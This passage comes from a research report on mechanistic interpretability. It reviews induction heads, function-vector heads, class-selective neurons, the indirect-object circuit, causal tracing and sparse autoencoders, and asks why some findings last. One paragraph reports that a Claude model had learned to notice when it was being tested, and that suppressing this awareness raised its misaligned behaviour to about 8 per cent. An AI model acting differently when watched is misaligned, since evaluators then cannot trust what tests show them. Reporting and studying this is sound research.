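While $b$ and $c$ are close to zero, changing $a$ barely affects the loss, so training changes $a$ slowly. As all three grow, each makes the others grow faster, and the loss falls steeply after a long plateau. If $b$ and $c$ start at their final values, $a$ improves smoothly from the beginning.

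They then did the same with a real induction circuit. In this technique, which they call clamping, they supplied some of the circuit's steps in finished form from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. Supplying only the previous-token attention pattern made little difference to the jump. When they supplied everything that the first layer contributes, the jump took about 75,000 training iterations, down from 200,000. When they supplied all the matching, so that the model had only to learn to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly with no jump. It also fell fairly smoothly when the model had only to learn the matching within the induction head.

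Singh and colleagues concluded that the jump comes mainly from three parts that develop together: the first-layer head's record of the previous token, the matching of queries to keys, and copying. Earlier researchers had often assumed that copying was easy. Separating the parts also helped explain delays in the jump. Matching took longer to learn when the training data had more kinds of character, while copying took longer when it had more labels; neither change slowed the other part. This is good causal evidence, though it comes from very small models and a task that rewards only looking up labels.

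If this explanation is right, any mechanism whose parts are useless alone could form as suddenly as induction heads do, including a complicated one that nobody has managed to explain. A simpler mechanism with only one part might form gradually. An abrupt start therefore makes a mechanism easier to notice, but is a poor guide to whether it will be easy to understand.

The change is also less clear-cut than a single curve suggests, because all eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest one left the model with about 98 per cent accuracy, and so did removing the other seven together. Removing any one of the weaker heads had almost no effect. A researcher who only removed heads one at a time could have concluded that those seven did nothing.

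When Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one working head in the second layer instead of eight, it still learned the task, but later. In the full model, three previous-token heads in the first layer fed into the induction heads, with no fixed pairing between the two groups.

The training data seems to act gradually too. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training sample contributed to the formation of induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. If $\theta$ stands for a head's weights, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ for the loss on sample $z$, $f$ for a measure of the head's behaviour and $H$ for the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, the estimated influence of the sample is

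$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f.$$

This approximates how $f$ would change if $z$ counted slightly more in training. The most influential samples were spread evenly over the training period the researchers examined, with no cluster around the jump. When they replaced the influential samples in a 100-step window during the jump with influential samples from earlier or later, induction heads formed about as well. The induction score even rose noticeably when they left 95 per cent of the samples in that window out of training. Chen and colleagues think that progress accumulates steadily until the jump.

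### Moving induction and in-context learning together

A coincidence in time cannot show that induction heads cause in-context learning. Removing a head from a finished model is stronger evidence, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that this shows only that the model needs the head at that stage, not that the ability developed because the head formed.

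Olsson and colleagues intervened in that development by testing the changed architecture, in which each key mixes a token's own key with the previous token's. They reasoned that if induction heads were the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with this design should acquire it, and deeper models might acquire it earlier than usual. If induction heads were only one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and the deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

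This result is also evidence against the alternative explanation that the improvement comes from learning to combine heads across layers in general. A one-layer model can't do that, yet it improved once its heads could match on the previous token.

The experiment leaves other possibilities open because the new design gives every head access to the previous token, which could help with any use of that token, not only induction. Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They noted that induction might be the minimum needed for a large gain in in-context learning, with other mechanisms also contributing in large models, and that the mechanism could change later in training.

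Chen and colleagues changed induction heads and in-context learning together by altering the training data. Removing the samples with the most influence on induction heads, at most 10 per cent of the total, made the heads form later and weakened in-context learning. Repeating such samples increased both. Removing or adding the same number of random samples had little effect on the heads. However, many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML code, LaTeX or the same few letters over and over. Such text could also teach a model to use repetition through other components, and Chen and colleagues accept that hidden factors might be involved. The intervention also mainly changed how quickly the heads formed, since the models ended up with similar induction scores whether they saw more or fewer of these samples.

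Both experiments used the loss-based measure of in-context learning, and neither tested few-shot learning.

### Extra practice in copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did test few-shot learning. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text, into which they inserted short artificial passages. They call this procedure Bi-Induct. In the first version, each passage had 20 random tokens, a space, and then the same 20 tokens again. The second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and the third chose between the two orders by coin flip for each passage. A fourth set of models was trained only on natural text.

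If $t$ is the number of natural tokens seen so far and $T$ the number planned for the whole run, the chance of inserting a passage before the next natural text was

$$m(t) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right).$$

The share of inserted passages fell from half to zero, so most of them appeared early in training, when induction heads normally form. At each model size, all four versions trained for the same number of steps on sequences of the same length, so they used the same amount of computation. This meant that the inserted passages replaced some natural text.

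The extra practice increased induction activity in the two smaller sizes. Sabry and Belz took the highest-scoring heads in each layer and counted those with a positive induction score. At 0.13 billion parameters, the natural-text model had 3 and the best-performing Bi-Induct model had 5. At 0.5 billion, they had 7 and 8. The heads also appeared about two or three layers earlier in the Bi-Induct models. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had more such heads than the model with forward copying, 12 compared with 6, and its heads had higher early peaks. Sabry and Belz write in the paper's summary that Bi-Induct "reliably increases induction-head activity", which is too strong for the largest size. Practice at reversed copying produced hardly any heads that copy in reverse.

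Bi-Induct did not consistently improve few-shot performance. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best Bi-Induct models averaged 23.9 against 23.6 for the natural-text models at 0.5 billion parameters, and 24.3 against 24.2 at 1 billion. Both differences are within the noise. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the next item in a series, the models performed similarly at the smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at 1 billion.

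Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage change in average accuracy on the 19 tasks, first without the induction heads and then without the random heads.

| Training text | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6, +17.0 | −14.6, −4.2 | −19.5, −4.0 |
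| With forward copying | −4.9, +7.3 | −10.3, +3.8 | −14.5, −2.6 |
| With reversed copying | −5.3, +5.3 | −8.3, −1.2 | −12.9, +0.7 |
| With both | −19.2, 0.0 | −12.5, 0.0 | −8.7, −4.0 |

At every size, removing induction heads hurt the natural-text model most. Sabry and Belz infer that natural text leads a model to depend on a few induction heads, while extra practice creates heads that can replace each other. They distinguish a mechanism that is visible from one that is "load-bearing", meaning the model needs it to do the task.

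The first number in each cell of the table makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. Removing random heads improved the smallest natural-text model by 17 per cent, so these accuracies are noisy. Subtracting the effect of removing random heads still leaves the natural-text model the most dependent on its induction heads at the smallest and largest sizes. But at 0.5 billion parameters, its adjusted drop in accuracy is 10.4 points, compared with 14.1 for the model with forward copying and 12.5 for the model with both.

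Removal may also have done more damage to the natural-text model simply because that model lost more induction heads. Two per cent of a layer in these models is less than one head, and when counting heads, Sabry and Belz took at least one per layer. If they used the same rule for removal, they removed 30 heads from each 1-billion-parameter model. Only 12 of those had a positive induction score in the natural-text model, and only 6 in the model with forward copying.

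Sabry and Belz acknowledge that the loss of natural text also complicates the comparison. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, was 14.1 for the largest natural-text model and 14.9 for the Bi-Induct models of that size. The gap was wider at the smallest size, with 21.8 for the natural-text model and about 26 for the Bi-Induct models. The Bi-Induct models were therefore slightly worse language models, which could have hidden a benefit from induction. Still, the experiment shows that a stronger induction signature does not guarantee better few-shot learning, even when researchers train for that signature directly.

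### Heads that carry the task

Chen and colleagues found that in-context learning rose with induction, while Sabry and Belz found no steady gain. Their results may differ partly because they measured different abilities. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) had already argued this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, which compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

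When a prompt contains examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, the output of a function-vector head carries a representation of that task. Researchers can add this output to the model's computation on another prompt and make the model do the task without useful examples. To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt first averaged a head's output over normal prompts for a task, giving $\bar{a}$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples to make an uninformative prompt $\tilde{p}$, replaced the head's output $a$ with the average, and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer $y$:

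$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p}).$$

In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 per cent by both function-vector score and induction score. In the rest, the two groups overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores were related. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and the reverse was also true. Removing one kind of head could therefore also impair the function of the other.

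Yin and Steinhardt first found, as earlier studies had, that removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the test but kept the top function-vector heads in place. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. When they removed function-vector heads and kept the top induction heads, accuracy still fell sharply. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

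The results were different for the loss-based measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as models got larger. In models with fewer than 160 million, removing either kind had no clear effect beyond that of removing random heads. This is somewhat at odds with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose models were mostly below that size. Perhaps other heads compensate when a trained model loses its induction heads, or perhaps repetitive data improves the measure partly through other mechanisms.

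The comparison somewhat favored function-vector heads. A head's function-vector score measures how much it improves answers on few-shot tasks, while its induction score measures its attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt scored and tested the heads on different tasks, but it is still unsurprising that heads chosen for their effect on few-shot tasks mattered more for such tasks. A head that solves few-shot tasks partly by induction would also tend to have a high function-vector score, so it would have been among the protected heads. The experiment gives good evidence that a high induction score alone does not make a head important for few-shot learning, but weaker evidence that induction as an operation contributes little.

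The way the heads develop during training also suggests that induction has some role. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Alternatively, the changing heads may have taken on several roles. Removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form would help decide between these explanations.

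### Models that reuse their layers

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how researchers build it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) compared three models based on a design with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. The first was an ordinary model. The second started with four layers and grew by repeatedly copying four layers from its middle, after which the copies trained separately. The third, a looped model, had 28 distinct layers and ran eight of them twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

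Kapl and colleagues removed heads in the same way as Yin and Steinhardt and got consistent results. In all three models, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, and the loss-based measure depended more on induction heads. However, removing a larger share of the induction heads harmed the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures. With 9 per cent of heads removed, the harm from losing induction heads was greater for tokens later in the text. In the grown and looped models, but not the ordinary one, it eventually exceeded the harm from losing function-vector heads.

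Induction scores alone would not have shown this difference. The looped model's top scores ended up close to the ordinary model's, but it relied more on its highest-scoring heads than the ordinary model did. The grown model did have higher scores, but ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer model. Counting those ten separately would exaggerate how often training produces induction heads.

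In these experiments, the attention pattern is the clearest of the three signatures, though its causes are more mixed than the standard diagram shows. The sudden change is real, but gradual improvements in several parts can produce it. The link to in-context learning is well supported for predicting later tokens, especially in small models. The link to few-shot learning is disputed and varies with a model's size and design.

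### Whether sharpness makes errors easier to find

A sharp signature may still help research accumulate by making errors easy to find. The simple account made definite claims about each path into an induction head, so the Redwood researchers could show that it was incomplete. Yin and Steinhardt could rank the heads in 12 models, remove them, and find that few-shot accuracy barely changed. If nobody had agreed on which heads to remove, supporters of the original claim could have replied that the experiment had picked the wrong ones.

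But the signature did not make every error easy to find. An attention score cannot show that a head is unimportant for few-shot learning, and the striking coincidence in training probably made it easier to believe that induction heads were important for it. Yin and Steinhardt corrected that belief about three years after the 2022 paper by using a second kind of head as a control and separating two measurements that shared a name. They consider the choice of measurement the main reason earlier studies reached a different conclusion.

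The function-vector heads are a problem for the sharp-signature explanation. Their scores rise gradually through most of training, with no sudden start. Finding them takes thousands of prompts across dozens of tasks, while finding an induction head takes only repeated random tokens. Yet research on them has continued. Two groups described function vectors at about the same time, Yin and Steinhardt traced how the heads develop, and Kapl and colleagues studied them in new model designs. This is only one case, and the heads had other advantages, including a direct test of their effect and a connection to few-shot learning. Still, it suggests that a finding can become cumulative without an abrupt start or a quick test.

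If a sharply defined claim is false, researchers may refute it quickly and abandon that line of research, while a vague claim can survive for years because no result clearly contradicts it. Sharpness would then let researchers judge a claim sooner without making the claim more likely to hold up. To explain the contrast with stalled findings, sharpness would also have to help researchers replace a failed claim with a better one about the same mechanism, as it did when Redwood's researchers extended the simple account. Testing this would require comparing what happened after sharp claims failed with what happened after vague ones did.

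## Case histories of findings said to have stalled

The contrast also depends on the findings that supposedly stalled. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott listed several in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They wrote that companies and research institutes had put millions of dollars into interpretability over a decade and a half, and that of all the findings that caused excitement, "none have stood the test of time".

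Hendrycks and Hiscott give five examples. Feature visualization produces images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and images that nobody hand-picked are often hard to interpret. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a decision, but some barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. A team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The fifth example is sparse autoencoders.

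A shorter list, on a forum where many interpretability researchers write, includes saliency maps, neuron analysis and sparse autoencoders. Its author concedes that the last two may still be useful and that the charge is perhaps a bit harsh.

Both lists mix methods with findings. Feature visualization, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders are methods for looking inside a network, whereas an induction head is something researchers found inside one. A method disappoints if a simpler one does the same job better, while a claim about a mechanism fails if it is wrong and stalls if nobody builds on it. Sparse autoencoders are therefore most naturally compared with another method, such as ablation.

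Hendrycks and Hiscott also leave out induction heads, the obvious candidate for a finding that lasted. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) cites them as a success, crediting their discovery with improving state space models such as H3 and BASED, which are language models built on an alternative to standard attention. But he admits that interpretability has no comparable success in AI safety. Neither list is a neutral sample, because Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a rival approach that studies activity across many neurons, and Potts is defending his own field.

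Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) draw a fairer contrast in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They call induction heads a success story, and they describe class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one category of input, as a promising early candidate that misled researchers. Both are parts of trained networks, so the comparison is at least between two findings.

### Class-selective neurons

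*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two image classifiers of the same design. One had learned to name objects from 1.3 million photographs, and the other to name places, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million. Each layer of these networks consists of units, which are filters that respond to a pattern wherever it appears in the image. For each unit, the researchers showed online workers the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly, and asked them to name the common theme and mark any regions that did not fit. For about 60 per cent of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the regions fitted the theme.

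Surprisingly, the place network had learned to detect objects, although nobody had labelled objects in its training data. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional stage, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps. The objects that best distinguish one kind of place from another tended to have the most units detecting them (a correlation of 0.84). Another 115 units did not detect objects. The researchers did not remove any units, so they had only indirect evidence that the network used its detectors.

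Zhou, Bau and colleagues then automated the labelling of units in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). Their method compares the part of an image where a unit is active with the part that people have marked as, say, a lamp. They applied it to several network designs and training tasks, so by 2017 researchers had documented readable units in several kinds of network, whereas Elhage and colleagues later analyzed a single small model in detail.

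*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), however, criticizes network dissection for the loose match between units and concepts. The overlap score is the area shared by the region where a unit is active and the region labelled with the concept, divided by the total area the two regions cover. Even the best published examples scored no more than 30 per cent, and in the type of network rated most interpretable, only a small fraction of units scored above 4 per cent for any concept.

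Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter to a network's performance. If $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others, its selectivity is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

A unit has a selectivity of 1 if it responds to only one class, and a third if it responds twice as strongly to one class as to the rest. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's loss rose. In a small network that recognized handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In a network that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to raise the loss less.

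This test measured selectivity for classes, which is not quite what the 2014 study had reported. A lamp detector in a network that classifies places may respond to bedrooms, hotel rooms and living rooms, and so have low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined selectivity for features.

Some of the researchers behind the original finding replied within months. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that distinguished 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally common classes, complete failure on one lowers overall accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points, so an average over all classes could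 not have revealed a unit that matters to only a few.

For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. That figure overstates the effect a little, because the researchers took the largest drop among 365 classes, and chance alone will produce some large drops. But the affected classes made sense. Removing a waterfall unit had no comparable effect on overall accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also hurt accuracy on fountains and hot springs. The researchers confirmed that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to the overall damage from removing it, but found that it was a good guide to the damage to the worst-affected class.

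Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, intervened during training instead, adding a loss term that penalized or rewarded selectivity across the whole network. Penalizing it raised accuracy by more than 2 per cent in one network. In another, they reduced selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of roughly 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity made every network perform worse. They also suggested in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for anyone trying to understand how networks work.

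These experiments are good evidence that image classifiers do not need selective units. They are weaker evidence about the selective units in ordinary networks, because a network trained under a penalty can learn to solve the task differently. An ordinary network might still depend on its bed detector to recognize bedrooms.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) offered an explanation for why networks learn selectivity they don't need. The researchers measured selectivity in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, after every pass through the training data. It rose sharply during the first pass, then fell within a few passes in the early and middle layers, although it did not disappear. Penalizing selectivity in those layers from the start of training did lasting damage to accuracy, but starting the penalty after even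 one pass made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a finished network are left over from a brief period when they were useful.

In the last group of layers, by contrast, units stayed selective, and throughout training, removing the most selective ones did more damage than removing random ones. The object detectors from 2014 were also most common towards the end of the network, so the leftover explanation probably does not apply to the units that had attracted the most attention.

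Biderman and colleagues summarize this history in two sentences, writing that selective neurons "were revealed to damage model performance" and then turned out to be remnants of early training. The first statement presents an occasional effect as a general one, and the second omits both the last layers and the reply by Zhou and colleagues. They describe induction heads more favourably, writing that later studies "deepened and complicated" the link with in-context learning. One of those studies, by Yin and Steinhardt, found that large models hardly rely on induction heads for few-shot tasks. Biderman and colleagues therefore treat a complication as progress for one finding and as a refutation for the other. There may be good reasons for this difference, but hindsight labelling would also produce it.

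Research on readable units has continued. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) extends the work to image generators and concludes that each unit in a scene classifier matters to a specific set of classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that removing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz from an audio model impaired genre classification, while removing random neurons had no effect. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies "Rosetta neurons", which researchers identify by matching neurons across models. In several families of image models, and in language models, the share of Rosetta neurons with a single role rose as the models grew, while the share among other neurons fell or lagged behind. If that result holds up, the neurons most worth interpreting are those that recur most widely across models.

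### The indirect-object circuit

The indirect-object circuit is on neither list, but it fits AI Frontiers' general complaint that people eventually find exceptions to a mechanism's supposedly simple role. Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research described the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". The researchers traced this prediction to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others stop the name-mover heads from attending to "John", and the name movers then copy "Mary". When the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name.

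Later work undermined the idea that the model has one circuit for the task, though no single experiment overturned this result. When Rai and colleagues varied the sentences, only 3 of 21 pairs of variants had circuits that worked in both directions. Biderman and colleagues complain more broadly that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically do not know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a model trained from a different random seed. Tigges and colleagues have partly answered that question for this circuit.

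A more technical objection is that faithfulness, the usual score for circuits, may favour the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from the published circuit, which has 963 connections in their version. They made rival circuits of the same size by replacing anywhere from one connection to three quarters of them. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its predictions matched the intact model's. Then they checked how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts.

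The published circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99 per cent of the new prompts. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 87 per cent, because a circuit can output the right name even if it favours that name less strongly. When the researchers replaced the signals from outside the circuit with averages, as Kevin Wang and colleagues had done, the usual score was higher for the worse circuit in 33.9 per cent of the comparisons between the published circuit and a rival. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit matched the model's answer 6.6 percentage points less often, on average. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher in only 4.4 per cent of comparisons.

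Geng and colleagues argue that replacing signals from outside a circuit changes the conditions under which the circuit's components work, so a circuit can score well because it happens to suit the replacements. They picked 100 stubborn errors across several tasks, and restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of those errors. However, their own check on new prompts also replaces outside signals, so it is not a fully independent test of which circuit is better.

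The circuit seems to describe a real way that GPT-2 Small solves the task, though it is less certain that this exact set of connections is right. It is one of the most reused findings in the field. Conmy and colleagues used it to test automated circuit discovery, and Geng and colleagues later used it to test the scoring method. Researchers have learned more about the circuit even from studies that criticize it.

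### Factual recall

Language models can complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", and researchers have tried to find where models store such facts and how they retrieve them. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method called causal tracing. They ran the model normally and saved its activations, then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which usually made the model lose the answer. They then kept the noise but restored one saved activation at a time. If the answer became more likely again, the restored activation must have carried relevant information.

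In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), restoring middle-layer activations at the subject's last token had a clear effect, and much of it came from MLP blocks. Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks look up facts about the subject. In support, they edited the weights of a single middle layer, and the model then placed a landmark in a different city and answered related prompts accordingly.

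Peter Hase and colleagues tested the connection between tracing and editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers that tracing picks out. They found almost no such relationship, and editing often succeeded in layers where tracing had detected little. The tracing results could still be correct, since an edit in one layer can override information that normally passes through another. But successful editing was no longer evidence that researchers had found where the model stores a fact.

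Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried to explain the lookup itself, neuron by neuron. In "Fact Finding", a series of posts from December 2023, they studied how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters recalls which sport an athlete plays. They found that early MLP layers combine the tokens of the athlete's name into a representation from which the sport is easy to read. They could not explain how the neurons do this, and suspected there may be little to explain. An athlete's name gives little indication of the sport, so the model has to memorize the answers, and the calculation may have no meaningful intermediate steps.

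Factual recall is the clearest stall among the four histories. The reason may be that looking up an arbitrary fact has less internal structure than continuing a repeated sequence, where one short rule covers every case. The stall has little to do with how common or sharply defined the phenomenon is, since every capable language model recalls facts and it is easy to check whether the answer is right.

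Researchers have made more progress on how models combine facts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined prompts in which a model has to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that represent the state, and could change the model's answer by altering them. Identifying these neurons is a more modest result than explaining how the weights store the city's state.

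### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because their features might separate the roles that a single neuron mixes. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer model and decomposed the activations of a 512-neuron MLP block into more than 4,000 features, many of them far easier to interpret than the neurons. Another group reported similar results for small Pythia models at about the same time.

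According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the company's interpretability team took up sparse autoencoders because they might provide a readable account of any activation in a model, which would make many other problems easier. The team spent much of 2024 on them. Researchers judged progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the original activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but perfect reproduction was unrealistic, and nobody could tell how small the remaining error had to be before people could trust the features.

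The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data than one built on raw activations, but this was largely false. Attempts to make models forget specific knowledge also gave poor results. In one test, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving the autoencoders lower priority.

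The team later gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal and turned to problems with measurable results. It cites an example from Anthropic, where tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at noticing that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

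Google DeepMind still considers autoencoders a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for, such as features that represent whether a model knows facts about a person or place. If researchers already know what they are looking for, it recommends collecting examples and using a simpler method. The decision was about how much effort autoencoders deserved, and it was made by one team with a particular interest in AI safety.

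Other doubts concern the features themselves. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features, and that autoencoders produce plausible interpretations even of untrained models. Saliency maps failed a similar test. A plausible interpretation of a feature is therefore not enough to show that the model learned it.

Arora and colleagues also found that earlier studies had overestimated how many neurons a circuit needs. The usual comparison had measured an MLP block at its output, after it has mixed its neurons' signals. Measuring the neurons before this mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating each neuron's importance, a nearly complete circuit for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B needed only about 200 neurons, roughly as few as with autoencoder features.

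This result comes mostly from short, templated sentences. A small circuit may also contain neurons with several roles, so the result does not show that neurons are as easy to read as features. But it weakens one argument for sparse autoencoders and revives an approach that many researchers had abandoned. A list of stalled findings written in 2023 would probably have included neuron-level circuits, and one written in 2025 would have included sparse autoencoders.

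The autoencoders themselves are still in use. Kissane and colleagues used them to survey GPT-2 Small, and the features in Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs come from a closely related method.

### How the cases looked when researchers announced them

The table below codes the four cases and induction heads. Its second and third columns use only what researchers had published when they announced each finding. The last two columns describe what happened later.

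| Finding | How sharp it looked | Models at announcement | Follow-up | Why it slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads (2021) | High: attention fell where the weights predicted, even on random tokens | One small model in detail | Tests in dozens of models, theory, training experiments | The mechanism did not; researchers narrowed the claim about in-context learning |
| Class-selective neurons (2014) | Medium: a clear theme for about 60% of units, but no removal test | Two, of one design | Automatic labelling, image generators, an audio model | Selectivity predicted overall importance poorly, and networks could learn without it |
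| Indirect-object circuit (2022) | High on its own task: 26 heads kept 87% of the preference for the right name | One | Tests of automated methods, copy suppression, comparisons across models | Results depended on the sentences and on the scoring method |
| Causal tracing of facts (2022) | High: a clear peak at the subject's last token | Mainly one | Editing methods, "Fact Finding", circuits that combine facts | Tracing did not predict where editing works, and the neurons resisted explanation |
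| Sparse autoencoders (2023) | Medium: many readable features, but imperfect reconstruction | A one-layer model, and small Pythia models from another group | Surveys, larger models, attribution graphs | Simpler methods did as well or better on practical tasks |

Anyone who fills in such a table today knows how each case turned out. Fischhoff's students could not ignore an outcome they had read about, and the ratings of "high" and "medium" may be biased in the same way. A better procedure would be to remove names and dates from the original papers and have people who don't know the field rate them.

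Even so, the column on models is hard to reconcile with the ubiquity explanation. When researchers announced induction heads, they had no more evidence that the mechanism was widespread than they had for the other findings. For several years the evidence was stronger for class-selective neurons, since researchers had found readable units in networks with different designs and training, but that finding still met with doubts in 2018.

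The sharpness ratings fit the usual explanation slightly better, because both cases rated medium ran into problems. But causal tracing also produced a striking and real pattern, and researchers mistakenly inferred from it where an edit would work. Similarly, researchers drew too broad a conclusion about few-shot learning from a clear measurement of induction heads.

### Whether "stalled" is a fair description

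This report counts a narrowed finding as stalled only if work on the mechanism stopped. By that definition, class-selective neurons and the indirect-object circuit have not stalled. Causal tracing led to further work on recall, and researchers still restore or exchange activations to locate parts of a circuit, although the attempt to explain single facts neuron by neuron did stop. One leading laboratory made sparse autoencoders a much lower priority, but researchers still use them. Among Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples, the BERT neuron may be a better case of a finding that collapsed, because the pattern that had made it interesting did not appear in new data.

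Separating modest claims from broad ones also makes the contrast look weaker. The modest claims have mostly survived. Some units respond to beds, and removing one makes a network worse at recognizing bedrooms. The 26 heads produce the right name in the sentences for which researchers identified them. Autoencoders find features that people can read. Researchers have had to narrow or drop broader claims, such as the hope that autoencoders would make any activation readable.

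Induction heads followed the same course, since the attention pattern held up better than the claim about in-context learning. People who call induction heads a success are usually thinking of the pattern. If they judge other findings by the most ambitious claims made about them, part of the contrast comes from the different standard.

Some difference still remains. Researchers have proved theorems about the induction circuit, supplied its parts one at a time during training, and corrected the standard account of how it works. None of the other cases has quite this combination. The indirect-object circuit comes closest. It also began as a sharply defined result with a test that others could repeat, which supports the usual explanation.

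Because these four cases were chosen, they cannot show what share of sharp findings stall, or whether vague findings stall more often. They are also unusually well documented, because each finding was famous enough for other teams to test it and publish their results. The bed detector, for example, became controversial only because researchers at DeepMind thought such units were worth removing.

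## Audits of the published record and unequal follow-up

An obscure finding can stall without anyone counting it. The team may never write up its result, or may describe it only in an online forum. A later paper may present the failure as part of a success, or people may stop working on the finding without telling anyone. A search found no count of abandoned interpretability projects, though one may exist, so any figure for the share of failures that go uncounted would be a guess.

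### Results that nobody writes up

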